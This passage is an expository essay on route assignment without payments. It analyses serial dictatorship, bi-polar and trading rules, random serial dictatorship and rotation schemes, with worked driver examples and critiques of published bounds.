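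The rule is at fault, because these networks have room for every driver. Sun and Gutin (2018), in *Strong subgraph k-arc-connectivity*, quote a theorem of Shiloach that a one-way network has K routes that share no roads, for every choice of K origins and K destinations, exactly when it is K-edge-connected in the directed sense. The drivers miss this solution because each takes her cheapest route without regard to those who come after her. On one-way networks in general, no fast method can be expected to find room whenever it exists. Sun and Gutin recall that deciding whether even two drivers can both get through without sharing a road is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

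If the planner denies Ann any route that would leave a later driver without one, Ann's route depends on Ben's report, and Ben can gain by lying. Suppose Ann has first priority and the streets beyond the bridge are one-way, so that the square can be reached only over the bridge. Ben falsely reports the square as his destination. The planner moves Ann to her ring road to keep the bridge open for him, and Ben crosses the bridge and drives home at a cost of 2 instead of 6.

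Robotics researchers have long known that a fixed order can fail. Ma and colleagues show a two-robot problem that can be solved, but not by either order of priority, and another that only one of the two orders solves. They also show that every order works if each robot can wait indefinitely at its start and at its target without blocking the others, because each can then wait until every robot with higher priority has arrived. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gets the same guarantee by giving each agent a private garage at the start and removing it from the network on arrival.

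Drivers could wait in parked cars, much as robots wait in a garage, but if they could wait freely, road capacity would no longer be scarce. Under a static capacity, waiting makes no room on the roads. Each driver still has at least one route at her turn, whatever the order, if the roads with capacity for all n drivers connect every junction to every other.

### The loss has no limit in general

Such large roads guarantee a route but not a short one. Suppose we change two costs in the network with one bridge, so that Ann's ring road costs 3.1 and Ben's costs 1,000. Ann chooses first and takes the bridge because it saves her 0.1. Ben then has to take his ring road, and the total is 1,003, compared with 5.1 if Ben took the bridge and Ann took her ring road. Making Ben's ring road longer makes the ratio between these totals as large as we like, so no bound that depends only on the number of drivers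 can hold. Friedrich and colleagues note that prioritized planning for robots also has no guarantee on quality.

The example depends on Ben having no other route. Suppose the streets and ring roads are two-way and have plenty of room. Ben can then drive to Ann's house on the ring road she gave up (3.1), back along her street to the square (2), and home along his own street (1). His route comes to 6.1 instead of 1,000, and the combined total is 9.1.

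Serafino and colleagues turn this detour into an assumption, which they call "deviation on capacious paths". Let Pᵢ be driver i's route under the fixed order and P*ᵢ her route in a minimum-cost assignment. If she cannot take P*ᵢ because some road e on it is full, then c(e) drivers ahead of her use e. In the minimum-cost assignment she uses e, so at most c(e) − 1 others do. At least one driver j ahead of her therefore uses e under the fixed order but not in the minimum-cost assignment.

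Driver i can now detour by way of driver j. She follows P*ᵢ until it meets Pⱼ, goes back along Pⱼ to driver j's origin, and takes P*ⱼ, the route driver j gave up, to driver j's destination. Then she goes back along Pⱼ to the point where P*ᵢ leaves it, and follows P*ᵢ to the end. The assumption is that this detour always has room for all the drivers who come after driver j. (The printed formula for the room counts the drivers up to and including j instead, but the explanation that follows it makes the intention clear.)

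### The bound of 2ⁿ − 1

Write SDᵢ for the total cost of the first i drivers under serial dictatorship and OPTᵢ for the lowest possible total for those i drivers alone. With one driver the two are equal. For driver i, Serafino and colleagues show that

w(Pᵢ) ≤ OPTᵢ + SDᵢ₋₁.

If P*ᵢ is open, this holds because P*ᵢ is part of the assignment with total OPTᵢ. If it is not, she can take the detour. The stretches along P*ᵢ and P*ⱼ together cost at most OPTᵢ, and the stretches back along Pⱼ cost at most SDᵢ₋₁, because driver j is one of the first i − 1 drivers. Her cheapest open route costs no more than the detour, so it costs at most OPTᵢ + SDᵢ₋₁.

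Adding SDᵢ₋₁ to both sides gives

SDᵢ ≤ 2 SDᵢ₋₁ + OPTᵢ.

Each new driver can thus double the total so far and add one more optimum. If SDᵢ₋₁ is at most (2ⁱ⁻¹ − 1) times OPTᵢ₋₁, then, because dropping a driver never raises the lowest possible total,

SDᵢ ≤ (2ⁱ − 2) OPTᵢ + OPTᵢ = (2ⁱ − 1) OPTᵢ.

For n drivers the ratio is therefore at most 2ⁿ − 1, which is 15 for four drivers.

### Four drivers on a chain

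To show that the bound cannot be improved, Serafino and colleagues describe a chain in which each driver takes the next driver's road. In a version with four drivers, driver 1 lives at junction J1, driver 2 at J2 and so on, and all of them are going to a stadium. The road from J1 to J2 is 998 metres long, the road from J2 to J3 is 1,996 metres and the road from J3 to J4 is 3,992 metres. J1 has a 1,000-metre road to the stadium, while J2, J3 and J4 each have a 1-metre road there. J4 also has a second road to the stadium, 7,985 metres long. All the roads are two-way, with capacity 1 in each direction.

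In the best assignment, all four drivers use their own short roads, and the total is 1,003 metres. Under the order 1, 2, 3, 4, driver 1 saves a metre by driving to J2 and using driver 2's road. Driver 2 then has to go to J3 and use driver 3's road, driver 3 takes driver 4's, and driver 4 is left with the long road.

| Driver | Best assignment | Fixed order | Turning back past J1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
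| 1 | 1,000 | 999 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1,997 | 1,998 |
| 3 | 1 | 3,993 | 3,994 |
| 4 | 1 | 7,985 | 7,986 |
| Sum | 1,003 | 14,974 | |

The distances are close to 1, 2, 4 and 8 kilometres, and the ratio is 14.9. The ratio approaches 15 as the chain's long roads get longer and the one-metre differences stay the same.

The last column shows the reason for the odd-looking numbers. Each driver who finds her own road full could turn back along the chain and use driver 1's 1,000-metre road, which is still free. The lengths have to make this slightly worse than going on, but in the printed version they do not. Driver 2 is indifferent between going on and turning back, and driver 3 is strictly better off turning back if the roads are two-way, which is the model's default. Driver 4 then keeps his short road, and the total is about 7 instead of 15.

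More seriously, the chain violates the assumption, and no change to the lengths fixes this. Driver 3 finds her road full because driver 2 is on it. Her detour by way of driver 2 leads back to J2 and along driver 2's own 1-metre road, a distance of 1,997 metres, which is about half of what she ends up driving. The assumption requires this detour to have room, but it has none because driver 1 is on the 1-metre road.

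Under the assumption as stated, the loss is in fact much smaller. The induction charges driver i for the routes of all the drivers ahead of her, but her detour runs back along the route of only one of them. Fix a cheapest assignment for all n drivers and write pᵢ for the cost of driver i's route in it. Then

w(Pᵢ) ≤ pᵢ + pⱼ + w(Pⱼ)

for some driver j ahead of her, unless her route in the cheapest assignment is open, in which case she pays at most pᵢ. The same inequality limits w(Pⱼ), by way of a driver still further ahead, and so on until the series reaches someone whose route was open. Altogether

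w(Pᵢ) ≤ pᵢ + 2(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

In the sum over all drivers, p₁ appears 2n − 1 times and every other cost appears less often, so the ratio is at most 2n − 1. For ten drivers this bound is 19, while the induction gives 1,023. For two drivers both bounds are 3, and a chain of two drivers can satisfy the assumption with a ratio arbitrarily close to 3.

The exponential bound holds under a weaker assumption, which the chain does satisfy. The assumption is that a driver who finds her road full can always move from one displaced driver to the next, using none of them twice, until she reaches a free place. In the chain, driver 3 can go back to J2, find driver 2's road full, and continue to J1, where the road that driver 1 gave up is free. Driver i's detour may run along the routes of everyone ahead of her, so its travel cost is at most OPTᵢ + SDᵢ₋₁. This is the bound used in the induction, and the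 chain shows that 2ⁿ − 1 cannot be improved.

This weaker assumption always holds when destinations can fill up but the roads to them cannot. Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2016), in *Truthful Facility Assignment with Resource Augmentation*, study this case, where a planner assigns people to facilities with limited capacity, such as doctors or parking places, and each person's cost is her distance from the facility. They prove that serial dictatorship has a ratio of exactly 2ⁿ − 1 in this setting. The upper bound also follows from older work on requests that arrive one at a time and each go to the nearest free facility. On a road network, the loss can therefore grow exponentially where drivers compete for bridges or exits that can all fill up, but it grows only in proportion to the number of drivers where every route a driver gives up has room for everyone behind her.

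The extra distance on the chain also depends on the order. If the planner takes the same four drivers in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, each gets her own short road and the total is 1,003 metres, the minimum. There are n! possible orders, as *Simultaneous Computation with Multiple Prioritizations in Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (2025) points out for vehicles and robots, and even the best order may not reach the minimum total. Ma and colleagues give a problem where the minimum is 48 but no order achieves less than 49.

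A planner who chooses the best order after reading the reports also gives up strategyproofness. If Ann and Ben both tell the truth, the better order puts Ben first. If Ann instead names the square, the better order puts her first, and she gets the bridge again.

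## Which other rules without payments are possible

The order of priority can still depend on the reports in more limited ways while the rule stays strategyproof. Suppose Ann chooses first, and the planner has announced that Ben comes next if she takes the north bridge and Cara comes next if she takes the south one. Ann gets her best route in either case, and neither Ben nor Cara can influence who comes second, so nobody has a reason to lie. Economists call this a *sequential dictatorship*. It is non-bossy only if the order depends on nothing in Ann's report except the bridge she takes. *Breaking Ties among Equals* has an example with houses where the first person's second choice decides who picks next, so she can reorder the others and still receive the same house.

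Serafino and colleagues studied which rules are strategyproof, Pareto optimal and non-bossy. For one family of networks, they found that the rules with all three properties form a set only slightly larger than the fixed orders of priority. This set excludes even the announcement to Ben and Cara.

### Two drivers who share first place

In a *bi-polar serial dictatorship*, two drivers share first place and the rest follow in a fixed order. Let Lena and Max be the two leaders, with Nora third. All of them start from a depot with three exits (a bridge, a tunnel and a ferry), each with room for one car. Beyond the exits there is room for everyone. The route costs depend on the exit:

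| Destination | Bridge | Tunnel | Ferry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harbour | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| University | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Before anyone reports, the planner divides the exits into two sets. Here the bridge goes into Lena's set, and the tunnel and the ferry go into Max's. The planner then reads the reports and takes these steps:

1. Find the exit on each leader's cheapest route.
2. If both leaders want the same exit and it is in Max's set, let Max go first and Lena second. Otherwise let Lena go first and Max second.
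3. Give Nora the exit that is left.

If both leaders are going to the harbour, both want the bridge. Lena gets it and has a travel time of 2, while Max's is 5. If both are going to the university, both want the tunnel. Max gets it and has a travel time of 2, while Lena's is 4. In the second case, Lena could gain priority by reporting the harbour as her destination, but the planner would then send her over the bridge, Max would still get the tunnel, and her travel time would still be 4.

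Reporting truthfully is also best for both drivers in general. If Max's favourite exit is in Lena's set, she goes first whatever she reports, so reporting truthfully gets her own favourite. If his favourite is in his own set, he gets it whatever she reports, because he goes first if she names the same exit, and otherwise she goes first and takes a different one. She can then get only one of the other exits, and reporting truthfully gets her the best of them. Likewise, Max gets his favourite by reporting truthfully if Lena's favourite is in his set, and otherwise he gets the best of the exits she leaves.

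Serafino and colleagues define the two sets as sets of routes rather than exits, which lets drivers manipulate the rule. In the network with one bridge, suppose Ann and Ben are the leaders, and Ben's set contains the route over the bridge to Ann's home. Ann goes first unless both want the same route and it is in Ben's set. If Ben tells the truth, the two favourite routes end at different homes, so Ann goes first and Ben's travel cost is 6. If he names Ann's home, they appear to want the same route, so he goes first. He then crosses the bridge and turns off at the square, with a travel cost of 2. The paper's proof divides the exits instead of the routes, and that version is strategyproof.

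### The characterisation and its proof

Theorem 6 of Serafino and colleagues covers networks where all drivers start at one origin, every road out of it has capacity 1, no road leads back to it, and the planner accepts only destinations on a given list. The theorem states that a rule on these networks is Pareto optimal, strategyproof and non-bossy if and only if it is a bi-polar serial dictatorship.

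The proof turns the problem of assigning houses or other objects into a road network. Each person receives at most one object and reports a ranking of the objects, possibly with ties. For every object, Serafino and colleagues draw one short exit road from the origin. For every possible ranking, they draw one destination. A road connects the end of each exit road to each destination, and its length is the object's place in that ranking. If a ranking puts the second object first, the road from the second object's exit road to that ranking's destination has length 1.

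Every route uses exactly one exit and no two drivers can use the same exit, so reporting a destination now amounts to reporting a ranking, and getting a route to getting an object. Any rule for the roads is therefore also a rule for the objects, with the same properties. If only bi-polar rules have the three properties for objects, then only bi-polar rules have them on this network.

Bogomolnaia, Deb and Ehlers proved the theorem for objects in *Strategy-proof assignment on the full preference domain* (2005). Their bi-polar rules may return several assignments when people are indifferent. If a rule must return a single assignment, it is efficient, strategyproof and weakly non-bossy exactly when it selects one outcome from a bi-polar rule. Serafino and colleagues leave out the distinction between weak and full non-bossiness.

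Sharing first place does little to reduce the social cost. Lemma 1 of Serafino and colleagues states that the ratio of a bi-polar rule still grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ. Their proof covers one division of the roads, on the chain of drivers who each take the next one's road. The result holds for every division, because we can give the two leaders very short trips elsewhere and place the other n − 2 drivers on the chain in their fixed order. The ratio can then come close to 2ⁿ⁻² − 1, which is 255 for ten drivers. Charikar and colleagues proved a stronger bound of 2ⁿ − 1 for matching. Their bound does not assume non-bossiness, so it also covers the trading rules described below.

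### Too many destinations

Serafino and colleagues write that their characterisation extends naturally to route assignment in general, and in their conclusion they describe the bi-polar rule as the only one with the three properties. Their proof supports a narrower claim, because it requires a destination for every ranking of the exits, including rankings with ties. Three exits have 13 such rankings, five have 541, and six have 4,683, so even the map of Rome, with 3,353 junctions, has too few destinations to cover every ranking of six exits.

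The number of destinations can be exponential. Although the theorem is not about computing time, this number also affects which rules are strategyproof. With fewer destinations, drivers have fewer possible lies, so more rules become strategyproof. With a single destination, the planner has nothing to learn from the drivers, and any way of assigning the best exits is Pareto optimal and strategyproof.

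The problem appears in the paper's own illustration, which has three drivers, three exits and six destinations, one for each ranking of the exits without ties. Each driver can hold a claim to one exit and trade it with the others. This rule has all three properties but is not bi-polar.

### Trading places at the depot

Suppose Lena holds the bridge, Max the tunnel and Nora the ferry. Lena is going to the university and Max to the harbour. Without a trade, Lena's travel cost is 4 and Max's is 5. If Lena and Max swap exits, each has a travel cost of 2.

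The general procedure is called *top trading cycles*, and Pycia and Ünver (2017), in *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources*, credit it to David Gale. Every driver points to the exit she likes best, and every exit points to the driver who holds it. Since the number of drivers is finite, the arrows must form at least one loop. Everyone in a loop leaves with the exit she points to, and the remaining drivers point again. A driver gains nothing by pointing to an exit she does not want, because any exit she could have obtained in one round is still available to her in the next if she waits.

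A bi-polar rule is the special case with two holders. The first two people own all the objects between them, each takes one of her own or trades with the other, and the rest then choose in a fixed order (Basteck and Lojkine 2025, *Power and freedom in mechanisms*).

With strict preferences (no ties), many more rules have the three properties. *Strategyproof Assignment by Hierarchical Exchange* (Pápai, 2000) describes a large class in which drivers trade exits as if they owned them, although nobody has property rights at the start. One driver may hold several exits, and when she leaves with one, the others pass to drivers who are still waiting. These rules also prevent two drivers from gaining by lying together and swapping exits afterwards. Pycia and Ünver found the complete class of rules with the three properties. It adds *brokers*, who can trade the exit they control but cannot choose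 to keep it. In one of their examples, a rule with a broker distributes the benefits more equally than any rule with only owners.

Svensson showed in 1999 that only serial dictatorships remain if the rule must also be neutral, meaning that renaming the objects makes no difference. A road planner has little reason to require neutrality, since a bridge and a ferry are not interchangeable.

Pápai proved that when preferences are strict, a rule is strategyproof and non-bossy exactly when no group can misreport together so that at least one member gains and none loses. Pycia and Ünver cite a result by Ehlers that no Pareto efficient rule prevents all such group misreports when preferences can have ties. Ties make such misreports easier because an indifferent driver can change her report to help a friend without making herself worse off.

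Trading does not give drivers more choice on average. Basteck and Lojkine consider n people and n objects, with every strict ranking equally likely for each person. Under every rule with the three properties, a person can choose from (n + 1)/2 objects on average, or 5.5 when n is ten. The rules differ in how they distribute this choice. When four or more people each start with one object and trade, everyone can choose from all the objects for some reports by the others, but one person can sometimes decide which of the n objects another receives. Under a bi-polar rule, one person's report can never move another person between more than two objects.

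### Why ties leave only two holders

Ties break the trade among three holders. Suppose Lena and Max both want Nora's ferry most. Lena's second choice is Max's tunnel, and Max's is Lena's bridge. Nora is indifferent between the bridge and the tunnel and likes the ferry least. Two assignments are Pareto optimal:

- Lena gets the ferry, Max the bridge and Nora the tunnel.
- Max gets the ferry, Lena the tunnel and Nora the bridge.

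If the planner chooses the first assignment and Nora names a destination for which the tunnel is strictly best, she trades with Max. She still gets the tunnel, but Max now gets the ferry and Lena gets the bridge. If the planner chooses the second assignment and Nora names a destination for which the bridge is strictly best, she trades with Lena. She still gets the bridge, but Lena now gets the ferry and Max gets the tunnel. So the rule is bossy whichever assignment the planner chooses.

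The same conflict rules out the announcement to Ben and Cara. If Ann is indifferent between the bridges, she can decide who comes second by claiming to prefer the bridge she would have been given anyway. This argument doesn't apply if the planner accepts some bossiness. Since Thomson found that the main merit of nonbossiness is technical, it may be reasonable to give it up so that more than two drivers can hold claims.

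### Routes that need two scarce roads

At the depot, each driver needs one scarce place, but a route across a city may need several. Suppose a one-way loop crosses a bridge and then runs through a tunnel, each with room for one car. Lena lives just before the bridge and holds the claim to it. Max lives just before the tunnel and holds the claim to that. A roomy ring road takes either of them anywhere at a cost of 20. Lena's destination is cheap to reach if she has both roads, but with only one she does no better than the ring road. Max's costs depend on where he is going:

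| Max's destination | Tunnel and bridge | Tunnel only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Station | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Market | 3 | 11 | 20 |
| Airport | 3 | 20 | 20 |

If Max is going to the airport and each driver keeps one road, both have to take the ring road. This is not Pareto optimal, because giving both roads to either driver would help that driver without hurting the other. A Pareto optimal rule must therefore give both roads to one driver. Suppose it is Lena.

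If Max is going to the market, Pareto optimality again requires that one driver gets both roads. Max cannot get them, because when going to the airport he could then report the market as his destination and cut his travel cost from 20 to 3. So Lena gets both, and Max's travel cost is 20. If Max is going to the station, just past the tunnel, he still cannot have the tunnel, because when going to the market he could then report the station and cut his travel cost from 20 to 11.

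Max therefore cannot use the tunnel he holds, even for a trip that needs nothing else. If he had won the first conflict, Lena's claim to the bridge would be worthless by the same argument, provided she has a similar range of destinations.

Root and Ahn (2020), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, prove a general version for strict preferences. With two people, a conflict is a pair of choices that cannot both be granted. If two conflicts have a choice in common, the same person must win both. With houses, a conflict arises only when both people want the same house, so conflicts over different houses have no choice in common and can have different winners. When people can receive two or more items, a bundle containing both contested items connects any two conflicts, so one person must win them all. In that case, for any number of people, only sequential dictatorships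 are strategyproof, Pareto optimal and non-bossy.

Assigning routes made of successive crossings looks even more like the problem in Monte and Tumennasan's *Centralized Allocation in Multiple Markets* (2015), where each person receives one object from each of several markets. There, too, only sequential dictatorships have the three properties. Letting drivers take turns picking one road at a time does not help either. Hosseini and Larson's *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems* (2015) proves that no rule has the three properties if someone picks both before and after another person.

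These theorems assume a wide range of possible rankings. Root and Ahn allow every strict ranking of the bundles, but a map with a fixed set of destinations produces far fewer. The argument against Max's claim, for instance, needed both a market and an airport. Root and Ahn's result also shows where trading can work. If each route uses at most one road that can fill up, conflicts over different roads have no route in common, and each road can have its own holder, as long as there are no ties. Little is known about the cases between that one and the loop. *Local Priority Mechanisms* (2023) shows that the existing theorems no longer apply after a small change to the constraint of one house per person, but its method finds rules that have the three properties and mix serial dictatorship with trading.

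## Drawing the order at random and taking turns

When routes need several scarce roads at once, a planner without payments can do little beyond setting an order of priority. Under *random serial dictatorship*, the planner draws the order at random, with all n! orders equally likely, and then assigns routes as under a fixed order. Ann and Ben each go first with probability 1/2. Ann's trip costs 3 if she goes first and 5 if she goes second, while Ben's costs 2 if he goes first and 6 if he goes second, so each has an expected cost of 4. The expected social cost is 8, halfway between the 7 and the 9 of the two fixed orders.

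### Truthful whatever the draw

Like the coin toss between Ann and Ben, random serial dictatorship is universally strategyproof, because whichever order the planner draws, no driver gains by lying.

Some rules are strategyproof only in expectation. Suppose the planner tosses a coin to assign a bridge to either Ann or Ben. Ann gets it on heads if she reports her home, and on tails if she reports the square. Her chance is one half either way, so lying gains her nothing on average, but if she learns that the coin came up tails, she will report the square.

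With a universally strategyproof rule, the planner can hold the draw in public before anyone reports. The guarantee also doesn't require drivers to care only about their average cost. Serafino and colleagues assume that drivers are risk-neutral, but someone with a train to catch cares about the chance of arriving in time, and a lie that leaves her average cost unchanged could raise that chance. Under random serial dictatorship, no lie lowers her cost in any draw, so she has no reason to lie, however she weighs the risks. This holds as long as the draw does not depend on the reports and nobody enters it twice under different names.

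### Equal chances and envy

Every driver is equally likely to get each position in the order. Two drivers with the same origin and destination therefore have the same expected cost, although one may end up on the bridge and the other on the ring road.

Charikar and colleagues cite a result by Bade about assigning objects. If a planner takes any deterministic rule that is truthful, Pareto optimal and non-bossy, and assigns its roles at random, everyone has the same chances as under random serial dictatorship. Much of the choice among rules with owners, brokers and trades therefore makes no difference once roles are random.

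Equal chances do not rule out envy. Suppose Lena, Max and Nora leave the depot with one place each on the bridge, the tunnel and the ferry. The ferry is a long way round for Lena and Max. Lena slightly prefers the bridge to the tunnel, and Max slightly prefers the tunnel to the bridge. Nora wants the bridge, then the ferry, and has no use for the tunnel. Lena gets the ferry whenever she comes last, which happens in two of the six orders. Max gets it in only one, when Nora goes first and Lena second. So Lena would rather have Max's chances. She can't get them by reporting his destination, because they would then compete for the tunnel, and each would get the ferry in two of the six orders.

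Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*, proved the exact limit on this envy. The value a person would expect from another person's object is at most √2, or about 1.41, times the value she expects from her own. The proof is long, but a much shorter argument gives a limit of 2. Each order has a counterpart in which Lena and Max swap places. Whichever of them comes earlier chooses from the same objects in both orders, so the object Lena gets when she is earlier is worth at least as much to her as Max's object in either order.

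A planner can remove the envy by using the *probabilistic serial rule*. People claim shares of their favourite remaining object at equal speed, and each share becomes a probability of receiving that object. Nobody prefers another person's chances to their own, but the rule isn't truthful. Charikar and colleagues show that its worst-case total cost also grows exponentially, roughly as 1.054ⁿ times the minimum.

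### Why the expected cost is at most n times the minimum

Under the capacious-path assumption, a bound for the random order follows from the one for a fixed order. A driver in a fixed order pays at most her cost in a cheapest assignment plus twice the costs, in that same assignment, of everyone ahead of her. The cost of the driver in position i therefore counts 1 + 2(n − i) times in the bound on the total. In a random order a driver has (n − 1)/2 others behind her on average, so her cost counts

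1 + 2 × (n − 1)/2 = n

times. If the assumption holds for every order, the expected social cost is at most n times the minimum.

Serafino and colleagues prove the same bound by induction, adapting Caragiannis and colleagues' proof for facilities with limited capacity. The induction also covers the case where every place can fill up, in which a fixed order can lose a factor of 2ⁿ − 1.

Suppose there are n drivers and n parking places. Let dₖ be the distance from driver k to her nearest place, and let OPT be the lowest possible total distance. Driver k goes first with probability 1/n and parks at distance dₖ. The other n − 1 drivers then choose in random order, and by the induction hypothesis their expected total distance is at most n − 1 times the lowest total still possible for them.

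That total is at most OPT + dₖ. Suppose driver k takes a place that the best assignment gave to driver j. Driver j can drive to that place, go back to driver k's starting point, and continue to the place driver k gave up. This costs no more than the two drivers' old costs plus dₖ, and nobody else has to move. The expected cost is therefore at most

(1/n) Σₖ [dₖ + (n − 1)(OPT + dₖ)] = Σₖ dₖ + (n − 1) OPT ≤ n · OPT.

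The last step holds because no assignment can give driver k a place closer than dₖ.

The induction has a gap on road networks. A driver who takes a parking place displaces one other driver, but a driver who takes a route can fill several roads and displace a different driver on each. Serafino and colleagues find a detour for only one of those displaced drivers. The averaging argument does not have this gap, because it follows one blocked driver at a time.

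The four drivers on the way to the stadium show how much the lottery helps. The 24 possible orders fall into four groups:

| Order of the drivers | Number of orders | Total in metres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 before 1 | 12 | 1,003 |
| 1 and 3 both before 2 | 8 | 2,999 |
| 1, 2, 3 in that order, with 4 before 3 | 3 | 6,991 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 14,974 |

The average is 2,999 metres, about three times the minimum, while the worst order gives about fifteen times the minimum. Lengthening the chain barely changes the expected ratio, which stays below (e² − 1)/2, or about 3.2, for any length. Drivers keep displacing one another only as long as they come in exactly the wrong order, and the chance of that shrinks faster than the distances grow.

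### How bad a random order can be

To make the lottery perform badly, the single drivers on the chain must be replaced by groups, so that the wrong order becomes likely. Caragiannis and colleagues put these groups on a straight line. Level 0 has one driver at position 1, and her place is just on the other side of position 0. Level i has 2 × 3ⁱ⁻¹ drivers at position 2ⁱ, with the same number of places right next to them, so levels 0 through i have 3ⁱ drivers in total. (Both Caragiannis and colleagues and Serafino and colleagues print the group sizes with one driver too many.) In the best assignment, everyone takes a place at her own level, and the total distance is about 1.

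Suppose the last driver to choose at each level does so after all the drivers from lower levels. The level 0 driver takes a place at level 1, which is slightly nearer than her own. The last driver at level 1 finds her level full and moves to level 2, and so on. With k levels, the last displaced driver travels 2ᵏ⁻¹.

For each level, the event has probability 2/3, because two thirds of the drivers up to that level belong to it. The k − 1 events are independent, so the expected total is at least

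(2/3)ᵏ⁻¹ × 2ᵏ⁻¹ = (4/3)ᵏ⁻¹.

The number of drivers is n = 3ᵏ⁻¹, so this is about n^0.262. Serafino and colleagues use the same construction on their chain and state a bound of order n, but their proof gives only n^0.262, so Caragiannis and colleagues put the ratio between n^0.26 and n. Using groups that quadruple the running total instead of tripling it raises the exponent to 0.292. This still left a wide gap. For 4,096 drivers, the proven loss is at least a factor of 11, and the upper bound is 4,096.

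Charikar and colleagues nearly closed the gap in November 2026. They prove that random serial dictatorship can produce a total distance on the order of n/√(log n) times the minimum. On the line, displacement can continue along only one route, and it may stop at each level. Their construction instead arranges groups of people and objects in a grid of levels and columns. Distances still double from level to level, but a displaced person can move to any column further along in the next level, so the displacement can continue by many routes. They also remove the groups that are too small to withstand random variation in the order. On average, at least one person at the deepest level then loses her place there, and her trip alone is on the order of n/√(log n) times as long as all the trips in the optimal assignment combined. With natural logarithms, √(log n) is under 4 for a million people, so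 it hardly changes the bound.

The construction also works for roads if each object becomes a short final road of capacity 1 leading to one shared destination, and every other road has room for everyone. With a shared destination, no driver has a private destination, and the whole loss comes from letting drivers choose greedily in a random order. So the bound of order n that Serafino and colleagues state is almost right when every road can fill up, although their proof does not come close to establishing it.

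The drivers who choose last bear most of the loss. Charikar and colleagues cite an earlier result that if the planner stops with k people still to choose, the expected cost so far is at most on the order of n/k times the minimum cost of assigning everyone. They use this to design a rule that stops the random order early and fits in the remaining people by moving some who have already chosen. This brings the worst case below n, to about n^0.79 times the minimum. They do not claim that the rule is truthful.

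### Choosing a good order

Instead of drawing the order at random, the planner can base it on anything the reports cannot change, such as registration dates, the drivers' known origins or traffic counts from earlier years. A planner who knows where the four drivers live and expects a match at the stadium can choose the best order, 4, 3, 2, 1, without giving anyone a reason to lie.

The planner could choose a better order by using the reports. Caragiannis and Rathi (2022), in *Optimizing over Serial Dictatorships*, study a planner who seeks the order with the highest total value by asking people what their best remaining choice would be worth to them if certain others had gone first. When each person receives one object, some order always achieves the highest total value possible. This is not guaranteed for robots planning paths, as the example with a minimum of 48 showed.

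A simple method for assigning objects lets people choose one at a time, always calling the person who would gain most by choosing next. It achieves at least half the highest possible total value, but no system of payments can make it truthful. Suppose Lena values the bridge at 1.01 and the tunnel at 1, while Max values them at 1 and 0.99. Lena is called first and takes the bridge. If Lena instead values the bridge at 0.99 and the tunnel at 0, Max is called first and takes the bridge, leaving her the tunnel. To stop Lena from pretending to be the second type when she is the first, the bridge may cost her at most 0.01 more than the tunnel. To stop the opposite lie, it must cost her at least 0.99 more, so no prices can prevent both lies.

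Payments do work for a cruder method. The planner picks c people at random, tries every order of them at the front of the queue and uses the best one. Each of them pays the loss that her stated values cause the other c − 1. This guarantees at least c/n of the highest total, provided nobody ever gains from having more people ahead of her. With 1,000 people and c = 4, the planner asks 96 questions to find the order and guarantees 1/250 of the highest total. With c = 6, the planner asks 4,320 questions and guarantees 1/167. Caragiannis and Rathi prove that no method that asks only polynomially many questions in n can do substantially better in general.

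They state that without payments, no truthful method can guarantee more than 1/n of the possible value, even with randomness. A random order achieves that, because each person has a 1/n chance of going first and getting her best choice. In their general model, a planner who cannot charge therefore gains nothing in the worst case by asking about values before choosing the order. These guarantees concern value gained, not travel cost, so a planner can secure half the possible value and still send drivers on routes many times longer than necessary.

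### Taking turns across days

Neither a fixed order nor a lottery takes account of how urgent a trip is. Asking drivers doesn't help if they can claim urgency without penalty, since everyone will. But most drivers travel again the next day, so the planner can use later trips to make up for a bad one.

Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*, propose that drivers take turns on the slower routes when roads slow down with traffic. In their example, three drivers make the same trip. When each chooses her own route, all three take 5 minutes. The assignment with the lowest total time has two drivers taking 3 minutes and one taking 6. If each takes the slow route one day in three, they all average 4 minutes and the total is the lowest possible every day.

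Such a rotation exists for any number of drivers with the same origin and destination. The planner keeps the number of cars on each route fixed and moves everyone one position along a list each day. After Q days, each of the Q drivers has used every route as often as every other driver. Shorter cycles are often possible. Suppose 18 drivers share three routes, with 4 drivers on a 15-minute route, 6 on a 14-minute route and 8 on a 9-minute route, for an average of 12 minutes. Moving everyone two positions a day cuts the cycle from 18 days to 9. The planner can also split the group, so that eight drivers alternate between 15 and 9 minutes and the other ten follow a five-day cycle with three days at 14 minutes and two at 9.

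Hoffmann and colleagues simulated this on the road network of Barcelona, with 2,078 pairs of origins and destinations. Moving from self-chosen routes to the best assignment saved 670 vehicle-hours a day, 2 to 3% of the total. The median cycle lasted 11 days, but 5% lasted more than 90 and the longest took 777, so they also tried a rule that gives the fastest routes each day to the drivers with the worst record so far. This rule does not always equalise the averages completely, but after ten days it had reduced their measure of inequity, based on squared differences in accumulated travel time, to 7% of its first-day level.

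Rotation is fair only among drivers who share an origin and a destination. For 17.5% of origin-destination pairs in Barcelona, the best assignment was slower on average than self-chosen routes, so those drivers lose time however they take turns.

The scheme also does not make following the plan a dominant strategy. Hoffmann and colleagues define their equilibrium by comparing the cycle with everyone returning to self-chosen routes, and they acknowledge that a driver may save time by deviating on a single day. If the 5 minutes in their example is the travel time when all three drivers take the short route, the driver assigned the 6-minute trip that day saves a minute by joining the others. They suggest monitoring and expulsion as optional remedies. They take origins and destinations as given and do not study false reports.

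With hard capacities, a planner can rotate the order of priority and keep the stronger guarantee. Ann goes first on even dates and Ben on odd ones. Over two days each has a total cost of 8, an average of 4 a day, which equals their expected daily cost under the lottery. Reports don't affect the order on any day, so telling the truth is best every day unless the other driver changes his own reports in response. Giving priority to whoever has had the worst routes so far would give drivers a reason to lie. Ann could request a trip she does not need on Sunday, be assigned the ring road without driving it, and have first choice on Monday.

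### Spending credits on urgent trips

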